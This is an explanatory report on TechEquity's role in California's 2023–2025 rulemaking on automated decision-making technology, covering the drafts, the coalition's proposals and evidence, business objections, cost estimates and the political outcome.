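# TechEquity and California's privacy rules on automated decision-making, 2023–2025

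## What was the agency deciding, and what is TechEquity?

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's main consumer privacy law. Between 2023 and 2025 it wrote rules on how businesses may use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or accept as a tenant. TechEquity, a California nonprofit that works on housing, labor and technology, pressed the agency for broad rules, mostly in joint letters with unions and civil-society groups. Business groups, legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom wanted narrower ones, and in July 2025 the agency's board adopted a much reduced version.

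Suppose a renter applies for an apartment in Fresno. The property company runs her application through screening software, which gives her a low score. A manager glances at the score, and the company turns her down. California's privacy law already gave her the right to ask a large business what personal information it held about her, but it did not settle whether she could find out how the software arrived at the score or refuse to be scored. It was also unclear whether the software had made a decision at all, since a manager looked at the score before the company rejected her. The central dispute became how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules.

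### The law and its instruction to the agency

The Legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) in response to a citizens' ballot campaign. More than 629,000 voters had signed petitions for a privacy measure, according to the findings in Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*. The CCPA took effect in 2020. It lets Californians learn what personal information a business has collected about them, demand its deletion and stop its sale.

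According to the same findings, the Legislature considered many amendments in 2019, some of which would have significantly weakened the law. The campaigners went back to the voters, who approved Proposition 24 in November 2020. It amended the CCPA, created the agency and added new rights, such as the right to correct inaccurate information. Both sides of the later argument could cite its text, which told the agency to carry out the law with the goal of "strengthening consumer privacy" while "giving attention to the impact on ...".

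Since the amendments took effect in 2023, the CCPA has also protected employees, independent contractors and job applicants. At a public meeting in May 2024, Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, called this "relatively rare" among American consumer privacy laws, according to the transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Pre-Rulemaking Stakeholder Session*, 2024). A rule about "consumers" can therefore cover the software that ranks job applicants or tracks warehouse staff, which is why unions and groups like TechEquity got involved.

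Proposition 24 left the details of people's rights over automated decisions to the agency. It required rules on "access and opt-out rights" where businesses use automated decision-making technology, including for profiling, as staff reminded the board in the agency's *Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2023). A business's response to an access request must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a description of the likely outcome for the person who made the request.

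The statute goes little further. It defines profiling, roughly, as automated processing of personal information to analyze or predict things like a person's work performance, health or preferences. It does not define automated decision-making technology (ADMT), as an article in the National Law Review pointed out. Another National Law Review article (2023) called the scope of the opt-out right "murky". So the agency had to work out which software and decisions count and when a business may refuse an opt-out. Under California law, a regulation is valid only if it is consistent with the statute behind it, but the short statutory text left a lot of room to argue about what "consistent" allowed.

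A separate instruction covers risk assessments, in which a business weighs in writing the privacy risks of using personal data against the benefits. The statute calls for businesses to submit these to the agency "on a regular basis", as quoted by one commenter in a file of submissions from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). Both instructions are in a list of 22 topics on which the agency must make rules.

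The CCPA binds only some businesses. An online guide, *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA/CPRA)*, gives three tests, and a for-profit business needs to meet only one of them:

- gross revenue above $25 million, a figure that the law adjusts for inflation
- buying, selling or sharing the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households
- earning at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information

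Nonprofits and government bodies generally fall outside the law. The Fresno renter would therefore have CCPA rights against a large property company but, in most cases, none against a couple renting out half of a duplex. The agency could not have changed that through the ADMT rules, because the limits are in the statute.

### What the early drafts proposed

The agency published its first ADMT draft on November 27, 2023, with a press release, *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023). The draft defined ADMT broadly, as any system, software or process that processes personal information and uses computation to make or execute a decision, or to "facilitate human decisionmaking". Under that definition, the rules would still have covered the software even if the manager glanced at the renter's score. By the spring of 2024, *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology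 (ADMT) Regulations*, a fact sheet by agency staff, described ADMT as technology that makes decisions or "that a person relies upon to make a decision". The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

The duties would have applied mainly to ADMT used for what the fact sheet calls a "significant decision", one to provide or deny things like housing, employment, education, insurance, lending, health care or essential goods such as groceries and fuel. The early drafts also covered some uses that involve no such decision: profiling people at work or school, profiling them in public places, profiling them to target advertisements, and using their data to train certain kinds of ADMT. As an example of profiling at work, the press release describes a keystroke logger that analyzes an employee's performance.

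The renter's proposed rights would have begun with a pre-use notice. Before running the software, the company would have had to explain why it wanted to use it, how the software worked and how the output would figure in the decision, so that she could decide whether to go ahead. The 2023 draft would also have required the company to disclose whether anyone had evaluated the software for validity, reliability and fairness, and what the evaluation found.

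If she opts out, the company has to handle her application without the software. Under the 2023 draft, it also could not keep any of her information that the software had already processed, and it had to pass her instruction on to its contractors. If she does not opt out, she can later use the access right to ask what the software produced about her and how the company used it. In the fact sheet's example, an employer that uses emotion-assessment technology in a job interview to score an applicant's predicted performance would have to give the applicant the score and explain how it affected the hiring decision.

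The exceptions to the opt-out right had arguably begun to loosen before formal rulemaking opened. Under the 2023 draft, a business could refuse an opt-out for security, fraud prevention or safety, or if it needed the ADMT to provide something the person had asked for and had no reasonable alternative. It had to show that it had no such alternative, for example by showing that another method would be less valid, reliable and fair, or would cause extreme hardship. The 2024 fact sheet lists different exceptions. Under the human appeal exception, a business did not have to allow an opt-out for a significant decision if the person could appeal to a qualified human decision-maker. For hiring and the assignment of work, a business could instead show that it had evaluated the ADMT, found that it worked as intended without discriminating, and put safeguards in place. Offering an appeal looks considerably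 easier than proving that no alternative exists.

Risk assessments differ from the other three because they don't require the renter to do anything. The agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), which accompanied the November 2024 draft, argues that people cannot reasonably avoid many privacy harms on their own, while businesses have technical and other means of finding and managing them. That draft would have prohibited a business from processing personal information where the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits.

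### The board and the timetable

Five board members run the agency, and only they can adopt rules. Under the agency's *Board Handbook* (2024), the governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members must stay free from outside influence and may not take instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed a member can replace them if they dislike the member's votes. Members can serve at most eight consecutive years. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, says that one member, Alastair Mactaggart, led the campaign behind the CCPA and wrote Proposition 24.

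A California regulation usually starts informally. The agency can invite comments, publish drafts and hold meetings, none of which has legal force. The formal stage begins when the agency publishes a notice with the proposed text, a statement of reasons and an economic analysis. The public then has at least 45 days to comment in writing. If the agency changes the text in response, it takes comments on the changes for at least 15 more days. After the board votes, the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, checks that the regulation meets legal requirements and files it with the secretary of state.

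The dates below come mainly from the agency's rulemaking record, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*. The February 2024 and January 2027 entries come from a policy tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *California Privacy Protection Agency announced approval of regulations on CCPA updates*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 10 – March 27, 2023 | The agency invites preliminary written comments |
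| November 27, 2023 | The agency publishes the first ADMT draft; the board discusses it on December 8 |
| February 23, 2024 | The agency publishes a revised draft |
| May 13, 15 and 22, 2024 | Staff hold public sessions in Los Angeles, Fresno and Sacramento |
| November 22, 2024 | Formal rulemaking opens with the November 2024 draft; the agency later extends the comment period from January 14 to February 19, 2025 |
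| May 9, 2025 | The agency issues the narrowed May 2025 draft, with comments due by June 2 |
| July 24, 2025 | The board adopts the final rules |
| September 22, 2025 | The Office of Administrative Law approves them |
| January 1, 2026 | The regulations take effect |
| January 1, 2027 | The ADMT requirements begin to apply |

The informal stage began before 2023 and lasted much longer than the formal one. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, said at the agency's Sacramento session that it had started asking for feedback on ADMT in the fall of 2021. That was about three years before the formal notice, and the vote came eight months after the notice. An advocate who waited for the formal notice would have found the main concepts already written.

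### TechEquity

Catherine Bracy founded TechEquity, known for most of its history as TechEquity Collaborative, and leads it as chief executive. She is a civic technologist who had previously worked at the nonprofit Code for America and run a technology office for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. The group's *Who We Are* dates its founding to 2016, while its *2024-2026 Strategic Plan* (2023) gives 2017. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Safeguards for Tech's Shadow Workforce*, Bracy got the idea in Oakland, where neighbors were protesting Uber's plan to move 2,500 jobs into an old Sears store across the street from her apartment. The neighbors expected higher rents and few of the jobs.

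TechEquity first organized tech workers, and says it has mobilized more than 7,000 of them for local campaigns. It also co-sponsored the Tenant Protection Act of 2019, a state law against unfair rent increases and evictions. Later it turned to the tech industry's products and employment practices. It studied contract workers at technology companies and helped pass a 2022 law on pay transparency. Samantha Gordon, its chief program officer, is a former union organizer.

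In housing, TechEquity investigated the kind of software that scored the Fresno renter. Its researchers looked at how landlords in California, North Carolina and Georgia use screening algorithms to accept or reject applicants, according to *Hannah Holloway*, the National Fair Housing Alliance's profile of the research manager who led the work. Bracy told the MacArthur Foundation that her group suspected the tools of breaking fair housing law, but that "it's really impossible to know without having that data". This helps explain why notice and access rules appealed to TechEquity, since they would require companies to disclose some of the information its researchers lacked.

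TechEquity had another reason for turning to regulators, according to the strategic plan. It had drawn up voluntary standards for companies that hire contractors and for companies that sell property technology. The plan says companies agreed with the standards in principle but were unwilling to change their practices, so TechEquity concluded that it would do better to change the rules for the whole industry. In the same plan, TechEquity announced a new program for 2024 on workplace technology, covering software used in hiring, performance management, discipline and firing.

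The MacArthur Foundation is TechEquity's best-documented funder. Its grants page, *TechEquity Collaborative*, lists seven awards between 2022 and 2025 worth about $1.4 million in all. The largest is $800,000 over three years from 2024. In its description of that grant, the foundation says TechEquity leads the California AI Campaign, which brings labor, civil-rights and other groups together on state AI policy. TechEquity's annual revenue is about $2.8 million, according to the latest figures on Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax returns. TechEquity says its institutional funders have no say in its policy positions.

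Some of the comments to the agency carry the name TechEquity Action instead. CalMatters, a California news organization, links the two names in its database of lobbying and testimony (CalMatters' *TechEquity Collaborative*), but cautions that such links rest on its own experts' judgment. The database does not give TechEquity Action's legal form. The name appears mostly in legislative work. For example, it headed a July 2025 coalition letter, TechEquity Action's *Support for SB 69 (McNerney) Artificial intelligence program* (2025), which backed a bill to build AI expertise in the attorney general's office.

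The first record of TechEquity taking part in this rulemaking is a joint letter on workers' data rights, which it signed in February 2024 alongside groups and researchers including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and UC Berkeley's Labor Center. It publicized the letter on March 20 in *To the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2024). No submission of its own from 2023 has come to light, though it may have signed a joint letter in the spring 2023 comment file. It was working on AI policy by December 2023, when it held a summit on the subject and the board first discussed the ADMT draft. MacArthur paid $19,000 toward the summit. Gordon spoke at the agency's Sacramento session on May 22, 2024, six months before formal rulemaking began.

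## What did TechEquity ask for, and on what evidence?

TechEquity's requests became more specific as the agency's drafts did. In February 2024 it signed a letter of general principles about workers. A year later it was backing edits to individual subsections and had extended its case to renters and patients. Throughout, it wanted the rules to cover software that merely helps a person decide, and wanted people to find out when such software had affected them.

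### The submissions

Thirty-four organizations, including several large unions and Consumer Reports, signed the joint letter of February 26, 2024. They argued for three principles rather than changes to the drafts' wording. First, they wanted the rules to cover every kind of employment decision, from hiring and pay to schedules and discipline, whether the software assists a manager or replaces one. Second, they wanted employers to disclose what information a system took in about a worker, what it produced and how they used the result. Third, they wanted workers to have the same control over their data as consumers, including a right to opt out and a role in their employers' risk assessments. In its March post about the letter, TechEquity wrote that workers who dislike an employer's monitoring policy currently have no option except to find another job.

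Samantha Gordon's testimony in Sacramento that May was more concrete. She also spoke for Annette Bernhardt of UC Berkeley's Labor Center, and she drew on TechEquity's interviews with contract workers in the tech industry. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, one worker did transcription to train an AI system and submitted about 500 files an hour to an automated reviewer. Sometimes the reviewer rejected a submission, and the worker got a vague error message and lost the whole batch and an hour's pay. Asked about recourse, the worker said, "you do it again". Others got emails warning that their output did not match the hours they had billed. A worker might finish 150 tasks in an hour when the system's expected number was different, and had no way to check where that number came from.

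Gordon said workers had described similar patterns in repeated interviews, but she did not say how many people TechEquity had interviewed or which companies were involved. Her examples are therefore hard to check and don't show how common such treatment is. They also support some of TechEquity's requests better than others. The worker whose pay was withheld after software rejected a batch lacked an explanation, but the software had made the decision by itself, so even a narrow definition of ADMT would arguably cover it.

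TechEquity added renters to its argument later in the year. In July 2024 it published *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), a survey of landlords and tenants. Toward the end of the year it addressed a post to the agency, calling in the title for transparency for "workers and renters".

After formal rulemaking opened, the coalition sent a much longer letter, dated January 9, 2025, with replacement text for individual provisions. TechEquity and 44 other organizations signed it. On February 18, the day before comments closed, TechEquity Action and People's Tech Project sent a short comment of their own. The comment makes six requests, under nearly the same headings as the January letter and in the same order (TechEquity Action, 2025). They concern the definition of ADMT, notice and access, the opt-out right, the contents of risk assessments, who takes part in those assessments, and the agency's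 power to act on them. The main difference is who would benefit, since the February comment often refers to "people" and "community stakeholders" where the January letter refers to workers and unions. The comment gives each request a single line, so the January letter is the best guide to what TechEquity wanted in practice.

### The definition of ADMT

The word "facilitate" in the 2023 draft had become "substantially facilitate" by November 2024. The change came before the November draft, although the coalition presented it as a change between those two drafts. At the Sacramento session in May, Maggie Oates of Consumer Reports complained that the definition had narrowed and asked the agency for examples of what "substantially facilitate" meant.

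The coalition objected that each business would decide for itself whether its software met the test. If the property company in Fresno concludes that the renter's score did not "substantially" facilitate the decision, it does not have to notify her. She never learns that there was a score, so she has no reason to complain to the agency. The coalition called this a "self-regulation regime". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, made a similar point in its own comment (CDT 2025). It described how an employer could avoid all the requirements, including the duty to disclose that it uses ADMT, when a person is supposed to make the final decision but in practice may never do so.

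The coalition somewhat overstated the problem when it wrote that neither workers nor the agency could challenge a business's conclusion. The agency can audit businesses and open investigations, as its general counsel had explained in Sacramento. But it would need a reason to pick one company over another, and complaints from people who have received notices are an obvious source.

The coalition pointed to New York City as evidence that employers would use such a loophole. A city law requires bias audits and disclosure for hiring software, but only for tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The coalition cited *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lukas Wright and colleagues of how employers had responded to the law. Oates, whose organization worked on the research with Cornell and Data & Society, told the agency that only 4% of major employers in the city had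 posted any of the required notices. She contrasted this with industry surveys in which 63% of respondents said they had automated part of their hiring.

The gap between those two numbers is suggestive, but they come from different groups of employers, and Oates acknowledged that there could be many reasons for it. Some employers may not use the software, and others may be ignoring the law. The more persuasive finding is the one that CDT took from the study, that the law's wording has limited anyone's ability to verify whether an employer is complying. An outsider who finds no notice can't tell an employer with nothing to disclose from one that has exempted itself. This is close to what the coalition feared for California. (Data & Society signed both coalition letters, so the study was not independent of the campaign that relied on it.)

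The coalition took its alternative definition from the State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for California's state departments. The manual defines an "automated decision system" as a computational process, derived from techniques such as machine learning or statistical modeling, that produces a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must be "used to assist or replace" human discretion and must materially affect people. The definition leaves out tools like spam filters, calculators and databases. The coalition added that "material" impact should mean the significant decisions and types of profiling already listed in the agency's draft.

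Under this definition, the Fresno company would have to ask whether it got a score and used it to help decide. An auditor could check that more easily than how much weight a manager gave the score. The coalition also had a political reason to like the definition, since Governor Newsom's administration would have trouble calling it unworkable when state procurement guidelines that followed from his executive order on AI already used it. Business groups wanted a narrower definition, and CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued that the November draft already exceeded the agency's statutory authority.

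### Notice and access

The coalition supported the overall structure of the notice and access rights and asked for three changes. The first was to expand the list of adverse decisions at work that would trigger a post-decision notice. The list in the November draft included firing, suspension, demotion and loss of pay. The coalition wanted to add discipline, such as probation or an involuntary transfer, and changes to hours and shifts. It argued that shift changes are common and can be very disruptive for low-wage workers, especially women.

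It also wanted people to receive comparison data, because an employee who learns that software rated her 62 can't do much with the number unless she knows what other people got. The November draft said a business "may" provide the range of possible outputs or summary statistics, such as the five most common results and the share of people who received each. The coalition asked the agency to restore an earlier version that required businesses to provide this information. That requirement would have helped Gordon's workers, who could not tell whether 150 tasks an hour was fast or slow.

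Finally, the coalition asked for an explicit right for workers to use a representative, so that a union with signed permission could request the information on a worker's behalf. The coalition cited research showing that people find data-access rights hard to use, particularly if they lack money or expertise. Representation probably has another benefit that the letter does not spell out, because a union that collects answers from fifty workers can see patterns that none of them could see alone.

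The coalition gave no cost figures, but it thought all this would cost employers little because they already have much of the information for a pre-use notice and can automate the notices. Employers could give them to applicants when they apply, and to employees at onboarding and once a year afterward.

### The opt-out right

In the coalition's view, the November draft's exceptions for employment left workers with almost nothing of the opt-out right.

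The coalition wanted to remove three of the exceptions, covering hiring, the assignment of work and pay, and the profiling of workers. To use these exceptions, businesses first had to evaluate their software. The coalition argued that this condition added no protection, because the draft did not define the evaluation and the risk-assessment rules already dealt with discrimination.

TechEquity wanted to keep the exception for security, fraud prevention and safety but tighten it. A business would have to show that the software was "strictly necessary" and proportionate, a standard from European data-protection law, and would have to put any allegation of fraud in writing with specifics. TechEquity was responding to problems in gig work, where a platform may suspend a driver's account for fraud because facial-recognition software failed to recognize the driver.

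That left the human appeal exception. The coalition's worry was that the person hearing the appeal works for the same business and will tend to trust the software. It cited research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. So it proposed conditions, several of them adapted from a European Union directive on platform work and from the US rules on sex discrimination in education:

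- The reviewer must have training, enough resources, no conflict of interest and no part in the original decision.
- The employer may not punish a reviewer for overturning the software.
- The worker may submit evidence and bring a representative, and must get written reasons.
- If the decision violated the worker's rights, the business must correct it within 14 days and take steps to prevent similar ones.

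For hiring, firing, discipline and pay, the coalition wanted human review before the decision as well as after it. The employer would have to evaluate the person independently of the software's output, and could not rely on any output it could not corroborate. It would also have to answer an appeal within 14 days, where the draft allowed 45 to 90. The coalition pointed out that many people live paycheck to paycheck and can't wait three months to learn whether they still have a job.

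The independent evaluation is the most demanding of these proposals. An employer that uses software to rank 5,000 applicants would have to assess each of them by other means, which would remove most of the reason for buying the software. But this condition would apply only to employers that wanted to refuse opt-outs. Others could let people opt out and review those applications by hand. If few people opted out, that would be much cheaper, so the coalition's package would in effect have made it easier to offer a real opt-out than to avoid one.

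The coalition wrote that full protection would ultimately need legislation. The February 2024 letter had already accepted that "common sense and feasibility" would matter in designing any opt-out.

### Risk assessments

The coalition wanted the agency to specify more of what a business must include in a risk assessment. It also wanted workers to be involved in writing the assessment, and the agency to be able to overrule the result.

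The coalition proposed naming the harms that employers should look for: injuries from productivity systems that set too fast a pace, stress from constant surveillance, lost income, and interference with the right to unionize. The November draft asked businesses to describe their safeguards against discrimination. The coalition wanted them to describe safeguards against every harm they identified and to state what risk remained. It also wanted the agency to restore a ban on generic statements of purpose such as "to improve our services", which can justify nearly any use of data.

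The coalition proposed that businesses consult employees, contractors and unions during an assessment and then share it with them. It also asked the agency to restore a requirement that a business that consulted no outsiders explain why. Its case for involving workers was partly practical. It described hotel software that tells housekeepers which room to clean next without considering where their carts are, so they push heavy carts much farther and may miss their quotas. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University later worked with hotel workers and their union on a redesign meant to fix such problems.

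The coalition's last request concerned enforcement. Proposition 24 and the November draft both aimed to stop uses of personal data whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits. But each business would make that judgment itself, and the coalition found no clear procedure for the agency to disagree. In the coalition's example, a company earns a small profit from a use of data that could seriously harm people looking for housing or jobs. The company could certify that the benefits were greater and continue. The coalition's text would have let the agency demand more evidence, hold a hearing if it found probable cause, and then order the business to limit or stop the processing. This seems a modest addition, since the statute already contains the standard, but it would have had the agency second-guessing business decisions across the economy. The coalition did not discuss how many such cases a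 small agency could handle.

### The evidence about renters and patients

The February comment relies on a few examples, mostly from other people's research, such as reports of injuries at Amazon warehouses. The most striking example, and the weakest, is TechEquity Action's statement that insurers had used algorithms "with a 90% error rate" to deny claims by older Medicare patients. The comment presents this figure as fact, but its footnote cites a news article whose headline makes clear that the figure is an allegation in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

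Its housing figures come from TechEquity's own survey, which found that 37% of California landlords follow screening tools without using their own discretion and that only 3% of renters knew about the companies that screened them. TechEquity ran the survey with Wonyoung So, a doctoral candidate at MIT. Cint, a market research firm, recruited and paid the respondents, who answered between January 18 and February 5, 2024. The final sample was 1,106 renters and 407 landlords in California. The researchers removed responses that were gibberish or failed attention checks. They also compared the landlords with a federal survey, which suggested that the sample was broadly representative. The survey covered something few people had measured, but all its data is self-reported, and TechEquity acknowledged that the sample was less comprehensive than it would have liked.

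The 37% are landlords who chose "Follow the recommendation/score" when asked how they used what the screening service gave them. Another 60% said they reviewed it individually against the applicant's other characteristics. The phrase about not using their own discretion is TechEquity's interpretation, though a reasonable one. It is less clear what these landlords were following, because TechEquity gives the percentages for the whole landlord sample, yet about a third of the landlords said they received only the underlying reports, such as credit records. Either some landlords answered about scores they did not get, or the percentages leave out those who skipped the question. Zillow, which 51% of the landlords used, offers neither scores nor recommendations, according to the same study.

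The figure is also less relevant to the definition of ADMT than its place in the comment suggests. A narrow rule would arguably cover landlords who simply follow the score, because they have let the software replace their judgment. The dispute was mainly about landlords like the 60% who look at the score and then decide. In addition, 57% of the landlords in the sample had four units or fewer, so many are probably too small for the CCPA to cover.

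The 3% is accurate as a count of renters who named a screening company, but less accurate as a description of what renters knew. The survey asked renters to type in the name of the company that had screened them. Thirty-five named a screening company, 843 gave their landlord or property manager, and 228 didn't know. A renter can know that some company ran a check without remembering which. Some landlords may also have done the screening themselves, in which case the renter's answer was right. Still, very few of these renters could have said where to send a request for their data, which supports the case for notice better than the 37% supports the case for a broad definition.

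TechEquity drew some larger conclusions that the survey doesn't support. It multiplied the 37% by California's 5.9 million renter households to suggest that landlords might be assessing as many as 2.2 million of them in ways that violate fair housing law. This treats a landlord with two units and one with two hundred as if they housed the same number of people. TechEquity also found that Black and Latino renters were much less likely than white renters to report that a landlord had accepted their application, even after controlling for factors such as income. But the renters and landlords were separate samples, so nobody knows which of those renters had been scored by software. TechEquity acknowledges in the paper that it does not establish a causal link between automated screening and racial disparities, but elsewhere in the paper it describes the surveys as evidence that the software is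 making disparities worse.

In April 2025, after the comment period had closed, the group published a follow-up study of 600 tenants and 100 landlords in each of two states, Georgia and North Carolina. The results resembled California's, but TechEquity (2025) cautioned that the samples were modest and that the findings needed further research.

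## Why did business groups, legislators and the governor want narrower rules?

TechEquity thought the November 2024 draft was too weak, but business groups saw it as an attempt by a privacy regulator to write California's AI policy. They argued that the agency lacked the authority, that its definition of ADMT would cover ordinary software, that compliance would cost billions of dollars, and that elected officials should make that policy.

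### Legal authority

One industry commenter made an especially detailed case for narrower rules in a letter submitted to the California Privacy Protection Agency and dated February 19, 2025, based on the phrase "automated decisionmaking technology" in Proposition 24. The commenter argued that, in ordinary English, something is automated if it runs without human control. The phrase also comes from European privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the commenter listed eleven American states whose opt-out rights have the same limit.

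On this reading, the agency could regulate software that replaces human decision-making, such as an algorithm that picks a college's students with no human input. It could not regulate software that carries out a decision people have already made. For example, if a law firm promises a bonus to everyone who works more than a certain number of hours, the program that finds those people isn't deciding anything. The agency also could not regulate software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The Fresno manager who looks at the renter's score and then rejects her would be making a human decision, which the agency could not regulate.

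The commenter also doubted that voters had meant to authorize so much. Proposition 24 has more than 20,000 words but mentions automated decision-making in only one sentence, and the official voter guide did not mention the subject. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025) went further and denied that the statute creates any separate right to opt out of ADMT. The chamber thought the agency could only explain how existing opt-outs, such as the one for the sale of data, apply when a business uses ADMT. It also objected to pre-use notices, because the statute describes information that a business must give on request.

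TechEquity's ally ACLU California Action replied in its *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025) that the agency may write rules to further the law's purposes, "including, but not limited to" the listed topics. One of those purposes is to let people control how businesses use their information. The ACLU traced this idea to 1972, when voters added privacy to the state constitution. In the ballot argument, voters were warned about information being properly collected for one purpose and then used for another.

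In the other reply, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, and the Consumer Federation of America wrote that the agency's authority was clear because the statute orders rules on ADMT "including profiling" (EPIC's *Comments to the CPPA on Proposed Regulations* (2025)). In June, EPIC (2025) added that the rules must cover predictions of people's performance at work, which the statute includes in its definition of profiling. This seems to be the better argument. Managers usually read a performance prediction before deciding, so a definition of ADMT limited to decisions made without people would leave out much of what the statute names.

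The comparison with Europe also supports the agency more than the industry commenter acknowledged. Proposition 24 leaves out the word "solely", which European law includes. In the same letter, the commenter argued that because Proposition 24 leaves out the word "significant", voters had rejected Europe's focus on "significant" decisions. By that reasoning, voters would also have rejected "solely".

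Business groups had stronger arguments about some of the details. CalChamber noted that the draft regulated the training of "artificial intelligence" separately from ADMT, although the ballot measure never uses the term "artificial intelligence". The objection to pre-use notices also has some basis in the text, but people can hardly opt out of software they haven't heard about. The agency narrowed the draft before any court ruled on it, so nobody knows how much of it a court would have upheld.

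### Ordinary software

The November draft excluded everyday tools like calculators and spellcheckers, but only if they did not execute, replace or substantially facilitate a decision. That condition repeated the definition of ADMT, so the exclusion did nothing. The draft's example of ADMT was a spreadsheet that runs regression analyses, a standard statistical method, on employees' performance records. In a typical think tank response, *California Should Narrow Proposed Definition of Automated Decision-Making Technology*, TechFreedom warned that the definition would cover "virtually any software". Another think tank, ITIF (2025), complained that it captured low-risk tools at a high cost and with little benefit to consumers.

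These complaints were partly right, because the circular exclusion was badly drafted. But the opt-out and notice duties applied only to the uses listed in the draft, so a manager who used a spreadsheet to plan a budget would not have had to notify anyone. If she used it to choose whom to fire, the rules might well have applied. TechEquity's side wanted them to, since the age of the software makes little difference to the person who loses the job.

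EPIC, like the coalition, preferred the State Administrative Manual's definition. That definition would have fixed the circular wording but not satisfied business groups, because it covers any score used to "assist" a decision.

Their complaint about advertising was more persuasive. The draft let people opt out of ads based on their activity on a business's own website, such as a store's suggestion that a customer buy more of the cleaning supplies she bought last month. Proposition 24 lets people opt out of ads based on their activity across different businesses, but does not mention a store's ads to its own customers. The ACLU wanted the broader right because the narrower one lets large platforms like Meta and Google keep targeting people with data the platforms collect themselves. None of TechEquity Action's six requests in February concerned advertising, so opponents were objecting in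 part to provisions that TechEquity had not made a priority.

Business groups also predicted that people would ignore the notices. The industry commenter compared them to the cookie banners that European rules produced, which most people click away without reading. It added that a plain-language account of how a complex model works may be too simple to be accurate. EPIC cited a Consumer Reports survey in which 83% of Americans said they would want to know what information an algorithm had used to decide whether to interview them for a job. People who want that information may not read a notice, but they apply for jobs and apartments much less often than they visit websites, so the comparison with cookie banners fits the advertising rules better than the decisions TechEquity cared about.

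### The cost estimate

Opponents could take their main number from the California Privacy Protection Agency. Its *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that the proposed rules would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year, with an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years. That count of businesses is at the top of the range given by the California Department of Finance (2024), which was 13,000 to 52,000.

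The estimate covered a whole package of rules, and the ADMT provisions were less than a quarter of the first-year cost:

| Requirement | Estimated first-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
| ADMT | $835 million |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

Staff expected the benefits to be much larger, averaging almost $19 billion a year over the decade. But all the benefits they could quantify came from reduced cybercrime, which they attributed to the audits and risk assessments. They could not put a figure on consumer benefits such as greater transparency and less discrimination, so the ADMT rules had an estimated cost but no quantified benefit.

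CalChamber asked two consultants to review the estimate. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) argued that it was too low because the agency had left out health insurance and other non-wage pay, out-of-state companies that sell to Californians, and the ongoing cost of running a manual process for people who opt out. The last omission matters most for ADMT, and the criticism seems fair. The consultants also suggested that the rules could cost tens of billions of dollars a year by slowing the adoption of AI. That figure is much more speculative, because they took a Goldman Sachs forecast of AI's effect on the world economy and assumed that the rules would stifle some fraction of it.

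Genest and Williams also found a mistake in the agency's estimate of the benefits. To project future cybercrime losses, the agency divided the total growth in losses between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, then compounded the result. Losses from corporate data breaches had grown about sixfold, which is 30% a year with compounding. The agency's method gave 66% a year, which would have produced a 35-fold increase over the same period. With the corrected rates, projected losses to California businesses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

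The agency multiplied reported losses by five to allow for unreported crime and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total. Under those assumptions, the corrected figure still implies savings of about $5.8 billion in 2036, well above the expected yearly cost. Genest and Williams disputed both assumptions, though, and without the multiplier the savings would be only about $1.2 billion. The Department of Finance generally accepted the agency's methods but asked it to explain several results, including a projected 36% rise in investment across the state.

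On cost, EPIC argued that California would not impose a unique burden because Colorado's AI law already required much of the same work. That was a reasonable point in February 2025, but Colorado later postponed its law.

### Who should decide?

CalChamber objected to the agency's five unelected board members adopting policies that the Legislature had considered and dropped. Its examples included AB 1651, a 2022 bill on workplace technology, and AB 2930, a 2024 bill that would have required impact assessments for automated decisions. Legislators had removed the agency's role from AB 2930 before the bill failed.

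The argument for deferring to the Legislature has some political force but little legal force. When a bill fails, existing law stays in place, and that law included the voters' instruction to write rules on ADMT. TechEquity and its allies replied that many of the groups making this argument were opposing similar bills in the Legislature. CalChamber's filing supports this, since it cites a 2022 post in which the chamber labeled AB 1651 a "job killer".

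Later in 2025, the Legislature passed SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on those systems to discipline or fire someone. Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13. In his veto message, he agreed that such systems can harm workers but called the notice requirements unfocused and the restrictions too broad. He also wanted to see how well the agency's new rules worked before the state passed more legislation.

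In April Newsom urged the agency to do less, and in October he cited its rules as a reason for the Legislature to wait. The two positions are compatible if he wanted light regulation regardless of who wrote it. But workers had been told to look to elected officials, who did not enact these protections that year.

### How opponents pressed the agency

Board members raised the first doubts. Lydia de la Torre, one of the board's original members, voted in 2024 against advancing the ADMT rules and later resigned, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Outgoing CPPA Board Member Discusses Rulemaking and Looming Privacy Issues*. On November 8, 2024, Alastair Mactaggart cast the only vote against opening formal rulemaking, according to Consumer Watchdog. The transcript of that meeting lists speakers from the California Grocers Association and NAI, an advertising trade group (California Privacy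 Protection Agency, 2024).

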